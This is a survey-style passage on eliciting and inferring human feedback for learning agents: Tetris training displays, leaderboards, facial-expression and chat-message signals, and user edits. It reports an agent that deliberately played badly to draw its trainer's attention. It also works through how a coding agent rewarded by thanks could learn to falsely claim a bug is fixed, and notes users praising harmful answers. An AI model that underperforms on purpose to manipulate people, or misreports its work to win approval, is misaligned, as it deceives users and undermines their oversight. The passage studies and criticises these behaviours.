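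## Agents that try to keep people giving feedback

An agent can also try to make people more willing to give feedback. If trainers go quiet because they can't see whether their feedback helps, a display of the agent's progress might keep them going. Researchers have tried such displays, as well as leaderboards, notifications and an agent that played badly on purpose when its trainer went quiet. Several of these methods got people to train for longer, but the agents didn't always learn more.

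### Two bar charts above a Tetris board

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues recruited people online to train a TAMER agent to play Tetris. Participants could train it as often as they liked for seven days. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of the screen and analysed data from 51 people. Sixteen saw only the game, and another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other 19 saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

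The program calculated this uncertainty by finding the three most similar positions in which the trainer had already given feedback. If d1, d2 and d3 are their distances from the current position, with d1 the smallest, then

uncertainty = 0.55 × d1 + 0.3 × d2 + 0.15 × d3

Suppose the distances are 4, 6 and 10, so the uncertainty is 5.5. When the trainer presses a key, the current position joins the list at a distance of 0. The three smallest distances are now 0, 4 and 6, and the uncertainty drops to 2.1. The drop is the same whether she presses the right key or the wrong one.

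The table compares the two groups with the people who saw only the game, whose agents cleared 926.5 lines a game after training.

| | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Pieces placed during training | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Feedback key presses | 1.7 times | 3.9 times |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

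People who saw the performance chart gave more feedback in total than people who saw only the game, but less per piece. They watched 5.7 times as many pieces but made only 1.7 times as many key presses, or about 30% as much feedback per piece. The chart seems to have increased how much they watched more than how much feedback they gave. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave about 1.4 times as much feedback per piece as those who saw only the game.

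Feedback declined with both charts, though much more slowly with the uncertainty chart. By 2,800 pieces, everyone who saw only the game had stopped training, while some people in the other two groups were still going. The charts therefore worked at least partly by keeping people training for longer.

The evidence that the performance chart affected feedback is fairly weak. Li and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Their p-value for this effect was 0.03, which would be about 0.06 in the more common two-tailed test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The uncertainty chart's effect would still be statistically significant in a two-tailed test.

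### Why more feedback didn't make better players

The agents trained with the uncertainty chart received the most feedback and played worst. But neither the performance chart (p = 0.27) nor the uncertainty chart (p = 0.24) produced agents that differed significantly from those trained by people who saw only the game. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that performance information improved the agents. A larger experiment would be needed to confirm this and to find out whether the uncertainty chart did any harm. There is no sign that nearly four times as many key presses helped.

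Much of the extra feedback came too late to make a difference. The agents improved only during roughly the first 600 pieces of feedback, and some people gave thousands more. By then, the agents' simple model of the trainer's feedback may have had little room to improve.

People may also have pressed keys just to make the uncertainty bar shrink. To test this, Li and colleagues took the records of people who had seen only the game and added random praise or criticism to some of the moves that had received no feedback. They then trained new agents on the altered records. When they added feedback to 25% of these moves, the new agents' scores and average uncertainty came close to those of the agents that people had trained with the uncertainty chart. After the first 400 pieces, adding feedback to 50% matched the uncertainty better, which suggests that trainers became even less careful once the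 agent had stopped improving.

The simulation shows that careless key presses could explain the low scores, but not that they did. The researchers chose the percentage to fit the data, and other kinds of poor feedback might fit as well. People with the uncertainty chart also commented on a wider range of positions, including odd ones where the pieces had piled up in the middle. Within that group, those who concentrated on fewer kinds of position trained better agents.

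Li and colleagues summarize the problem with a management saying, "you get what you measure". The aim of the game is to clear lines, so a trainer who tries to raise the number of lines cleared is trying to improve the agent. The uncertainty score, however, fell with every key press, and the researchers chose it because they expected it to bring in the most feedback.

A better display would mark a position as uncertain only if feedback could change the agent's move there. It could also have a "no opinion" key, so a trainer could clear the bar without teaching the agent something she doesn't believe. Li and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to give feedback helps only if they don't feel forced to judge moves they have no strong view about.

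Showing uncertainty can even reduce feedback, which may be a good thing. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which an agent used its gaze to show what it was unsure about and what it might do next. People gave it less redundant guidance, although the agent didn't learn any better.

### Leaderboards and notifications

People may also give more feedback if they can compare their agent with other people's. Li, Hung and colleagues tested this with 85 people on Facebook in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (2014). One group saw only the original training screen, and a second also saw a performance chart. A third saw the chart and a leaderboard of agents trained by their Facebook friends and other users. A fourth saw both and also got notifications about their rank when they weren't using the app.

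Both groups with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave feedback on more moves than the others, and their agents played better. Notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, which means a few people trained much more while the typical person trained less.

It is unclear whether the notifications improved the agents. The 2014 paper reports that they didn't, but the journal article on the experiment, *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), reports that they did. The article introduces a different way of scoring the agents, which may explain some of the disagreement.

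People who moved their mouse over the leaderboard more often also trained the agent for longer. The correlation was 0.60 without notifications and 0.89 with them. This doesn't show that the leaderboard motivated them, because someone who spends longer on a page has more time to move the mouse over any part of it.

In the larger museum study in Amsterdam, all 498 visitors in the analysis saw a performance chart while they trained Mario, and 289 of them also saw a leaderboard with the first names, latest scores and ranks of the people in their group. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, found that the leaderboard significantly improved the agents' performance (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01).

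They also wrote that the leaderboard increased feedback during the first 1,000 steps. But in the longer account from 2020, Li and colleagues describe this only as a trend that wasn't statistically significant. The leaderboard therefore seems to have led to better agents without clearly increasing feedback.

The leaderboard may have improved scores by keeping people focused on points. A visitor who could see that her brother was winning might have been less inclined to teach Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earned no points. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the improvement came partly from discouraging people from teaching what they otherwise would have taught. That would be a serious drawback for a household robot, which should learn how its owner wants her kitchen cleaned even if this ranks it below the neighbours' robots.

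### Playing badly to get attention

In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to get more feedback without showing the trainer anything new. They made a TAMER agent play Tetris worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. They expected the worse play to attract the trainer's attention, as a pupil's misbehaviour does, and to give the agent more examples to learn from.

The agent kept two running totals, a and b, which both started at zero. After each piece, it updated them as follows:

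new a = 0.2 × old a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2 × old a if she didn't

new b = 0.2 × old b + 1

frequency = a / b

If a trainer has commented on every piece for a while, a and b are both about 1.25 and the frequency is 1. If she does not comment on the next piece, a falls to 0.25 and the frequency to 0.2. A second silence lowers the frequency to 0.04, but one key press then raises it to about 0.81. The agent therefore responded almost entirely to the last few pieces.

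The agent ranked all possible placements by the feedback it predicted for each, then chose at random among the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the one in the middle and the worst. When people gave feedback less often, it was generally more likely to choose one of the worse placements.

The researchers compared three groups:

| Group | People | How the agent played |
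|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 | Always made the move with the best predicted feedback |
| Reactive | 30 | Played worse when its own trainer gave less feedback |
| Yoked | 30 | Played worse when a matched trainer in the reactive group gave less feedback |

The yoked group was meant to separate the effect of bad play from the effect of its timing. Its agents also made deliberately bad moves, but these did not depend on whether their own trainers had stopped giving feedback.

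Across all participants, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, but the greedy agents learned to play significantly better than both the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024). So in the full data, bad play made the agents worse without clearly increasing feedback.

Knox and colleagues then looked only at people who had trained their agents to clear more than 10 lines a game fairly consistently. They reasoned that if an agent plays badly anyway, its trainer can't tell when it is playing badly on purpose. This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. When they also left out the earliest moves, the reactive group gave feedback more often than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

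This selection alone could have created the difference. It kept 84% of the greedy group but only a third of each of the other two, partly because the researchers dropped both members of a matched pair if either one had failed. Someone who can train an agent that keeps making deliberately bad moves may be unusually persistent and might give a lot of feedback to any agent. The study may therefore be comparing ordinary trainers in the greedy group with the most dedicated trainers in another.

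The paper's introduction and conclusion nevertheless present the increase in feedback as a finding. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, repeats the claim that these agents received more feedback overall, without mentioning that this was true only of a selected group.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agents learned less. The first is that bad moves produce examples that help to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, while a good player mostly needs to tell the best few apart. Fitting the model to bad moves may even have made it less accurate about good ones. The second is that the bad play may have frustrated trainers, who then gave worse feedback. The researchers note that they could separate these explanations by retraining all the agents with feedback from the same fixed rule instead of from people. If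 the reactive agents still did worse, the choice of moves would be the cause.

### Whether deliberate mistakes are manipulation

A strong objection to this method, even if it worked, is that it misleads the trainer. When she sees the agent make a bad move, she will naturally think it has forgotten something or never learned it, when in fact the agent made the move partly because it predicted she would dislike it. She then spends time correcting a problem the agent created, and she may have been silent because she was satisfied.

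The agent may also learn little from her correction. If she judges by advantage and the agent chooses between two moves, worth 1 and 0, it can raise the average size of her feedback from 0 to 0.18 per step by making the bad move one time in ten. The extra feedback most likely only confirms what the agent already knew about the two moves.

In a game, a deliberate mistake meant to get a reaction wastes a few minutes. A coding agent that put a bug in a user's program for the same reason could do real damage if the user missed it. The user would also be right to trust the agent less afterwards, and might stop using it.

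Knox and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They consider "manipulation" the least speculative description of what their agent did, and write that the bad moves might also be a way of communicating with the trainer or punishing her for not paying attention. They conclude that an agent that can manipulate its trainer "should not necessarily use that power", and that designers should consider whether more training is worth the human effort. They mention the alternative of an agent that calls on people only when it lacks confidence. They also call it ethically questionable to deceive trainers to improve performance, in discussing their first experiment, where some students didn't know they were teaching.

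The best defence of the method is that learners communicate through their behaviour all the time. Knox and colleagues cite a robot built by Nicolescu and Mataric that showed it needed help by repeatedly trying an action it had failed at. But that robot couldn't do the action, so its behaviour showed its true abilities, whereas the Tetris agent misled trainers by playing worse than it could. Its designers could have removed the deception by telling trainers in advance that it would play worse if they stopped giving feedback, but trainers would still have had to keep giving feedback to get its best play.

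An agent may sometimes have a good reason to make a move it thinks is inferior, such as to find out whether the move is better than it looks. To a trainer, this can look exactly like misbehaviour. A designer can tell the two apart by asking whether the agent would still make the move if it didn't affect how much feedback the agent got.

Leaderboards and notifications also pressure people, but they can do so with true information. However, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that although a large amount of feedback helps training, it takes more effort from people, so designers usually want a robot to learn quickly from as little as possible. According to *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), robots that tried to win back people's attention have sometimes failed to make them more engaged and have even annoyed them.

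### Showing people what their feedback did

Some people stop commenting because they think the agent ignores them. An agent can respond by showing them what has changed, but it can easily give the same impression when nothing has. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots, including some in which the robot didn't learn from the teaching. In several of these, scripted movements and a responsive gaze were enough to make people behave as if the robot were learning. They exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it, but this didn't affect what it did later.

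A robot may update its model after every comment, but its teacher can't tell until its behaviour changes noticeably. She may decide that her comments have no effect just before the change becomes visible. A short, accurate message about what the robot has learned could prevent this.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested a display that compares what a person meant to teach with what the robot learned. 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle by showing it sets of three coloured shapes, and described in words what each set was meant to teach. A language model matched each description to the concepts the robot could learn. A teacher might write "different shapes and colors" but choose two circles and a square in three different colours. The robot would learn that the colours must differ but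 not that the shapes must, and the display would show the teacher that the lesson had only partly worked.

Richter and colleagues measure the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1 and give this example a score of 0.5. Their printed formula is

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

This gives 0 here, because the only concept the robot learned was one the teacher intended. Dividing by the two concepts she intended would give 0.5. The difference matters because if the display showed her a score of 0, she would think the lesson had gone perfectly.

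People who got feedback about their intentions taught significantly better than those who heard only how well the robot performed or got no feedback. They also better understood how the robot learned. This suggests that showing people where their teaching went wrong is more useful than showing them a score. However, writing down an intention every time takes effort, and someone who no longer presses a thumbs-up button is unlikely to do it.

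*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also found that guidance can improve teaching. People who received it reduced one measure of their teaching error by 83%, while a control group didn't improve significantly. In another task, the robot's performance didn't improve significantly, possibly because several behaviours earned the same total reward.

People can teach better without teaching more often. To find out whether these displays slow the decline in feedback, researchers would have to test them on the same people for months and let those people stay silent if they choose.

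A coding agent could use a similar display when it saves a correction. If a developer objects to American spelling in her documentation, the agent could show her the rule it saved so that she can fix it if it is too broad. But Zhou and colleagues found that language models sometimes break a rule after repeating it in their own plans, so showing her the saved rule doesn't prove that the agent will follow it. The agent would give her better evidence by pointing out the next piece of work in which the rule made a difference. After seeing this a few times, she may stop commenting on spelling, and the agent would have no reason to try to get her to resume.

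## Using signals people give without being asked

People who have stopped commenting on an agent still react to what it does. Someone who no longer presses a thumbs-down button may frown at a bad answer, ask again in different words, or correct the agent's email before sending it. None of this takes extra effort, and she has to do some of it to get the result she wants. But she doesn't mean it as a judgement, so the agent has to infer whether she is reacting to its work at all, which action she is reacting to, whether she is pleased, and whether she would want the same thing next time.

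### Predicting key presses from faces

In the museum study in Amsterdam, Li and colleagues filmed visitors' faces to find out whether expressions could replace key presses, which visitors made less often over time. They took the two seconds of video around each press and trained a neural network to tell from these clips whether the visitor had pressed the positive or negative key. They tested it only on visitors it had not been trained on. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

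| Condition | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% |
| Told that expressions would also train the agent | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told about expressions | 78% |

Visitors moved their faces more when they saw a leaderboard or believed the agent was learning from their expressions, which probably made the clips easier to classify. The 66% figure is therefore the best guide to what can be learned from ordinary expressions.

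The researchers then trained new agents on the recorded sessions, replacing each key press with the network's prediction. In the first three conditions, these agents did only slightly better than agents that received random feedback. In the fourth, they scored around 10 points, while agents that received the true sign of every press scored around 20. Both kinds got worse later, when the visitors had moved on to teaching complicated behaviour. Agents recovered if they learned from the original presses, which carried different weights. An agent may therefore need to know how strongly a person feels as well as whether they are pleased.

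The network only had to interpret faces when a visitor pressed a key. An agent that relied on faces alone would also have to tell whether a visitor was smiling at Mario or at her brother's joke. Li and colleagues leave open whether expressions are useful when nobody presses a key, which is when an agent would need them most.

Asking people to signal with their faces may also make them worse trainers. In their 2016 report on the study, Li and colleagues found that the request significantly harmed training by female visitors, especially girls under 13. This result covers only part of the sample, so it needs to be replicated, but the researchers had expected that the request might distract people from the keys.

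In a demonstration of DQN-TAMER, Arakawa and colleagues had a small robot car learn a maze partly from a person's facial expressions, captured live by a camera. The software counted a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. Random errors at this rate shrink the average feedback to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 of its true size without changing its sign. However, the researchers describe no comparison with a car that ignored faces, and DQN-TAMER also learns from a task reward, so we can't tell how much the expressions helped.

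Repeated readings can make up for random errors. If an agent reads expressions correctly 66% of the time, the majority of five independent readings is right 78% of the time. But if someone smiles in frustration whenever the agent fails, the agent will misread them every time.

### From reactions to rewards

The museum visitors knew they were training an agent, but in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), nobody asked the participants to teach. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not why.

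Six of the researchers first tried to read the reactions themselves. They watched each participant's face next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three objects by value. On average, they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance.

The researchers then trained a neural network to estimate an event's value from head movements and facial muscle activity around the time it happened. They gave the network no information about the game so that it could work with other tasks.

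An agent can use these estimates to work out what a person wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi starts by treating every ranking of the three objects as equally likely to be its owner's. It hits a parked car while she is watching, and from her expression the network estimates a 60% chance that this was the worst kind of event, 30% that it was the middle kind and 10% that it was the best. The taxi now assigns a 60% probability to the rankings that put parked cars last. If a second crash into a parked car gets the same reaction, that probability rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 78%.

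The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings the researchers had kept out of training. They also tried it live with ten new people. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi scored better than one that moved at random, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour.

Finally, they applied the network to recordings of 14 of the original participants watching a robot sort rubbish. Its scores, averaged across people, ranked eight of the robot's attempts fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 is a perfect match, and guessing would average 0).

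These results are promising given that the participants weren't trying to teach, but a taxi that moves at random is easy to outperform. The participants also had money at stake and nothing else to look at, whereas the owner of a household robot may be in another room. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people are usually busy with their own tasks and may react differently as their expectations change. Someone who winces at a crash on the first day may not react to one on the hundredth, so her expressions could fade for some of the same reasons as her comments.

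### What people type next

A user's next message often shows what she thought of the last answer. Researchers commonly look for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. They give a language model the conversation and a description of each kind of feedback, and have it label the user's messages. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted over 170,000 examples this way.

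Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations. Some conversations came from LMSYS, where people mainly tested and compared chatbots, and others from WildChat, where people used GPT models for everyday tasks. The table shows how many of the messages at each point in a conversation contained feedback.

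| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Feedback seems to become more common as a conversation goes on, the opposite of what happened with key presses. But satisfied users tend to leave, so the later messages come mostly from people who still want something. The LMSYS conversations also came from a set in which earlier researchers had found feedback. And Liu and colleagues define feedback broadly, counting "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer fell short, although the user may have thought of the label only when she saw the plot.

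The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how common feedback is. Its results for automatic detection imply in one place that about two thirds of messages contained feedback, and in another that about a quarter did. The percentages above are therefore uncertain, though hand-labelling clearly found feedback in many conversations. Most of that feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

Automatic detection of feedback worked poorly. In full conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. When it also had to separate praise from complaints, 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints. Newer models may do better, but a developer who trains on such labels without checking them could be using mostly wrong labels.

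### Training on follow-up messages

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) reports that follow-up messages worked well as training data in a game. A person and a model both saw ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select, usually over several messages. After a wrong choice, the person might write "not again". After a correct one, they might write "great!" or go on to the next shape.

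After each round of about 330 games, the researchers had the model's original version read the messages that followed each selection and label the selection as good or bad. They then trained the playing model on the selections labelled good. Over six rounds, the share of games completed successfully rose from 31% to 82%, without anyone having to rate anything. The method works because people express approval and frustration in similar words whatever the task, so a model can recognise "not again" as a complaint even if it can't tell which shape looks like a bat.

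The game also guaranteed steady feedback, because players had to keep writing until the model had selected the right shapes. Moving on to the next shape was good evidence that the last selection was right. In an ordinary chat, a user who moves on may be satisfied or may have given up. Chen and colleagues list switching to another task as a sign of failure, but tell the model that moving on to the next stage is often a sign of success.

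The last action in a game had no follow-up, so the researchers left it out of the training data. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) instead treats a missing reply at the end of a conversation as a sign that the answer was probably poor. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that people talk to for fun, but someone who asks how to convert a file will often leave because the answer worked.

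Liu and colleagues got mixed results from using the feedback in ordinary chats. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, sometimes from the request alone and sometimes from the request and the user's complaint. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers. They also tested KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely.

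The table shows the results with WildChat conversations. MT-Bench contains short questions and WildBench longer, more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
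| The same, taking the complaints into account | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |
| Original answers, using KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |

Taking complaints into account gave the best scores on short questions, but on long questions it did worse than ignoring complaints, and Vicuna fell below its score before training. Training on GPT-4o-mini's new answers to random requests also helped, so much of the improvement came from imitating that model. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Many of the messages the researchers treated as complaints may not have been complaints, which could also explain the poor results on long questions.

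### Whether the tests miss the benefit

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that unprompted feedback is useful but that automatic judges overlook the improvement it brings. They took 1,000 answers that users had criticised and had two models revise each answer, once with the criticism and once without. According to an automatic check, the larger model fixed the user's problem 89% of the time with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the criticism and 26% without it.

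The researchers then had a language model choose the better of two revisions, using only cases where the revision that used the criticism had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge preferred the successful revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If the judges in other studies make the same mistake, a model could learn from its users and still get a lower score.

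The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks from these figures. The check measured whether a revision addressed the criticism, which favours a model that was shown the criticism. On a sample of real cases, the check's results also matched a person's judgments only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

An experiment with planted errors gives firmer support, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. In that experiment, the check agreed well with a person (kappa of 0.81). The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback explaining the correction and 86.3% without it. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong also helped, but less. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised individual answers, though. They expect training to benefit too, but didn't test it.

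They also found that much feedback applies only to the person who gave it. A model classified 47.9% of the real examples as containing lessons for everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, her own assistant should remember this, but training a general model on her message could make that model worse for other users.

### Edits and interruptions

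When a person edits an agent's work, she shows what she would have preferred. Suppose an agent drafts a 200-word email to a supplier, and the user cuts it to 120 words, corrects the delivery date and sends it. The agent now has two versions and good evidence that she preferred the second. A developer can train a model on such pairs much as they would on paid raters' choices between two answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues that learns from users' edits in this general way.

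The agent still has to work out why she made each change. She changed the date because it was wrong, but she may have shortened the text because she likes short emails, because this supplier likes them, or because the order had changed. If she shortens nearly every email, the first explanation becomes more likely.

Text that the user leaves alone is harder to learn from. An unchanged draft was probably good enough if she sent it, but it may have been terrible if she never opened it. She may also leave small faults alone because fixing them isn't worth the time, just as people stop commenting on them. If she fixes only faults that would waste more than a minute of her time, an agent that learns from her edits will never find out about the rest.

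Interruptions are less specific than edits. Some Claude Code users, for instance, interrupt only because they have enough help to continue alone. An agent that treated every interruption as criticism could learn to avoid work that had gone well. It would do better to check what the user did next. A user who undoes the agent's changes probably disliked them, but one who keeps them and carries on probably didn't.

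### Signals that change meaning

A rephrased request may mean that the answer was bad or that the user now wants something slightly different. The balance changes as the agent improves. Suppose she rephrases after 50% of bad answers and, because she has thought of something new, after 10% of good ones. If 10% of the agent's answers are bad, the chance that a rephrased request follows a bad answer is

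(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.14 = 36%

If only 2% of the agent's answers are bad, the chance falls to 0.01 / 0.108, or about 9%. An agent that still treats every rephrased request as a complaint will then be wrong about 91% of the time, even though the user's habits haven't changed.

Her habits may also change as she gets used to the agent. She may write clearer requests and rephrase less, or she may correct its mistakes herself without telling it. Fewer rephrased requests could mean that the agent has improved, that she has become better at writing requests, or that she no longer expects it to get things right.

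An agent can probably best learn what a user's behaviour means early on, while she still comments often. If she tends to rephrase a request just before she complains, the agent can treat later rephrasing as a sign that she is probably dissatisfied. Cui and colleagues expect that a model of facial reactions would also work better if fitted to each person. But the agent would have to check its interpretation from time to time, for example by asking about a few randomly chosen answers.

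### Pleasing people instead of helping them

An agent that learns from people's reactions may learn to get good reactions without doing good work. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read some of these conversations and saw that users often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. If a developer rewarded answers just because users had praised them, the model could learn to give harmful ones.

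An agent that learns from thanks and complaints can learn to lie even when users have good intentions. Suppose a coding agent fails to fix a bug. If it admits the failure, the user thanks it 10% of the time. If it claims success, she thanks it 60% of the time, but 30% of the time she finds out and complains. With thanks worth 1 and complaints worth −1, honesty averages 0.1 and the false claim averages 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The agent would learn to lie, although she would prefer the truth.

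Other signals have similar weaknesses. An agent could get longer replies by being confusing, or fewer edits by writing drafts so short that there is little to change. A developer can reduce this risk by also checking the work itself, for example by testing whether a bug is fixed. But there may be no such test for the work where people's judgement matters most.

### Consent and privacy

The people in these studies had agreed to take part. The museum visitors signed consent forms, and parents signed for children. Cui and colleagues' participants also consented and learned more about the study afterwards. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. Liu and colleagues still warn that training on conversations can leak private information.

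Cui and colleagues also warn that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, to infer their beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. They add that a system trained mainly on some groups of people may misread others.

Telling people that an agent is learning from them can change how they behave. The museum visitors made stronger expressions, which were easier to classify, but someone could also fake a reaction to manipulate the agent. In a hospital, for instance, a person could teach a robot to get in other people's way.

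Keeping the recording secret would avoid this, but it would take away people's choice to withhold feedback. They can ignore a rating button, but they can't easily stop their faces from reacting, so they need to know when the camera is on and be able to turn it off.
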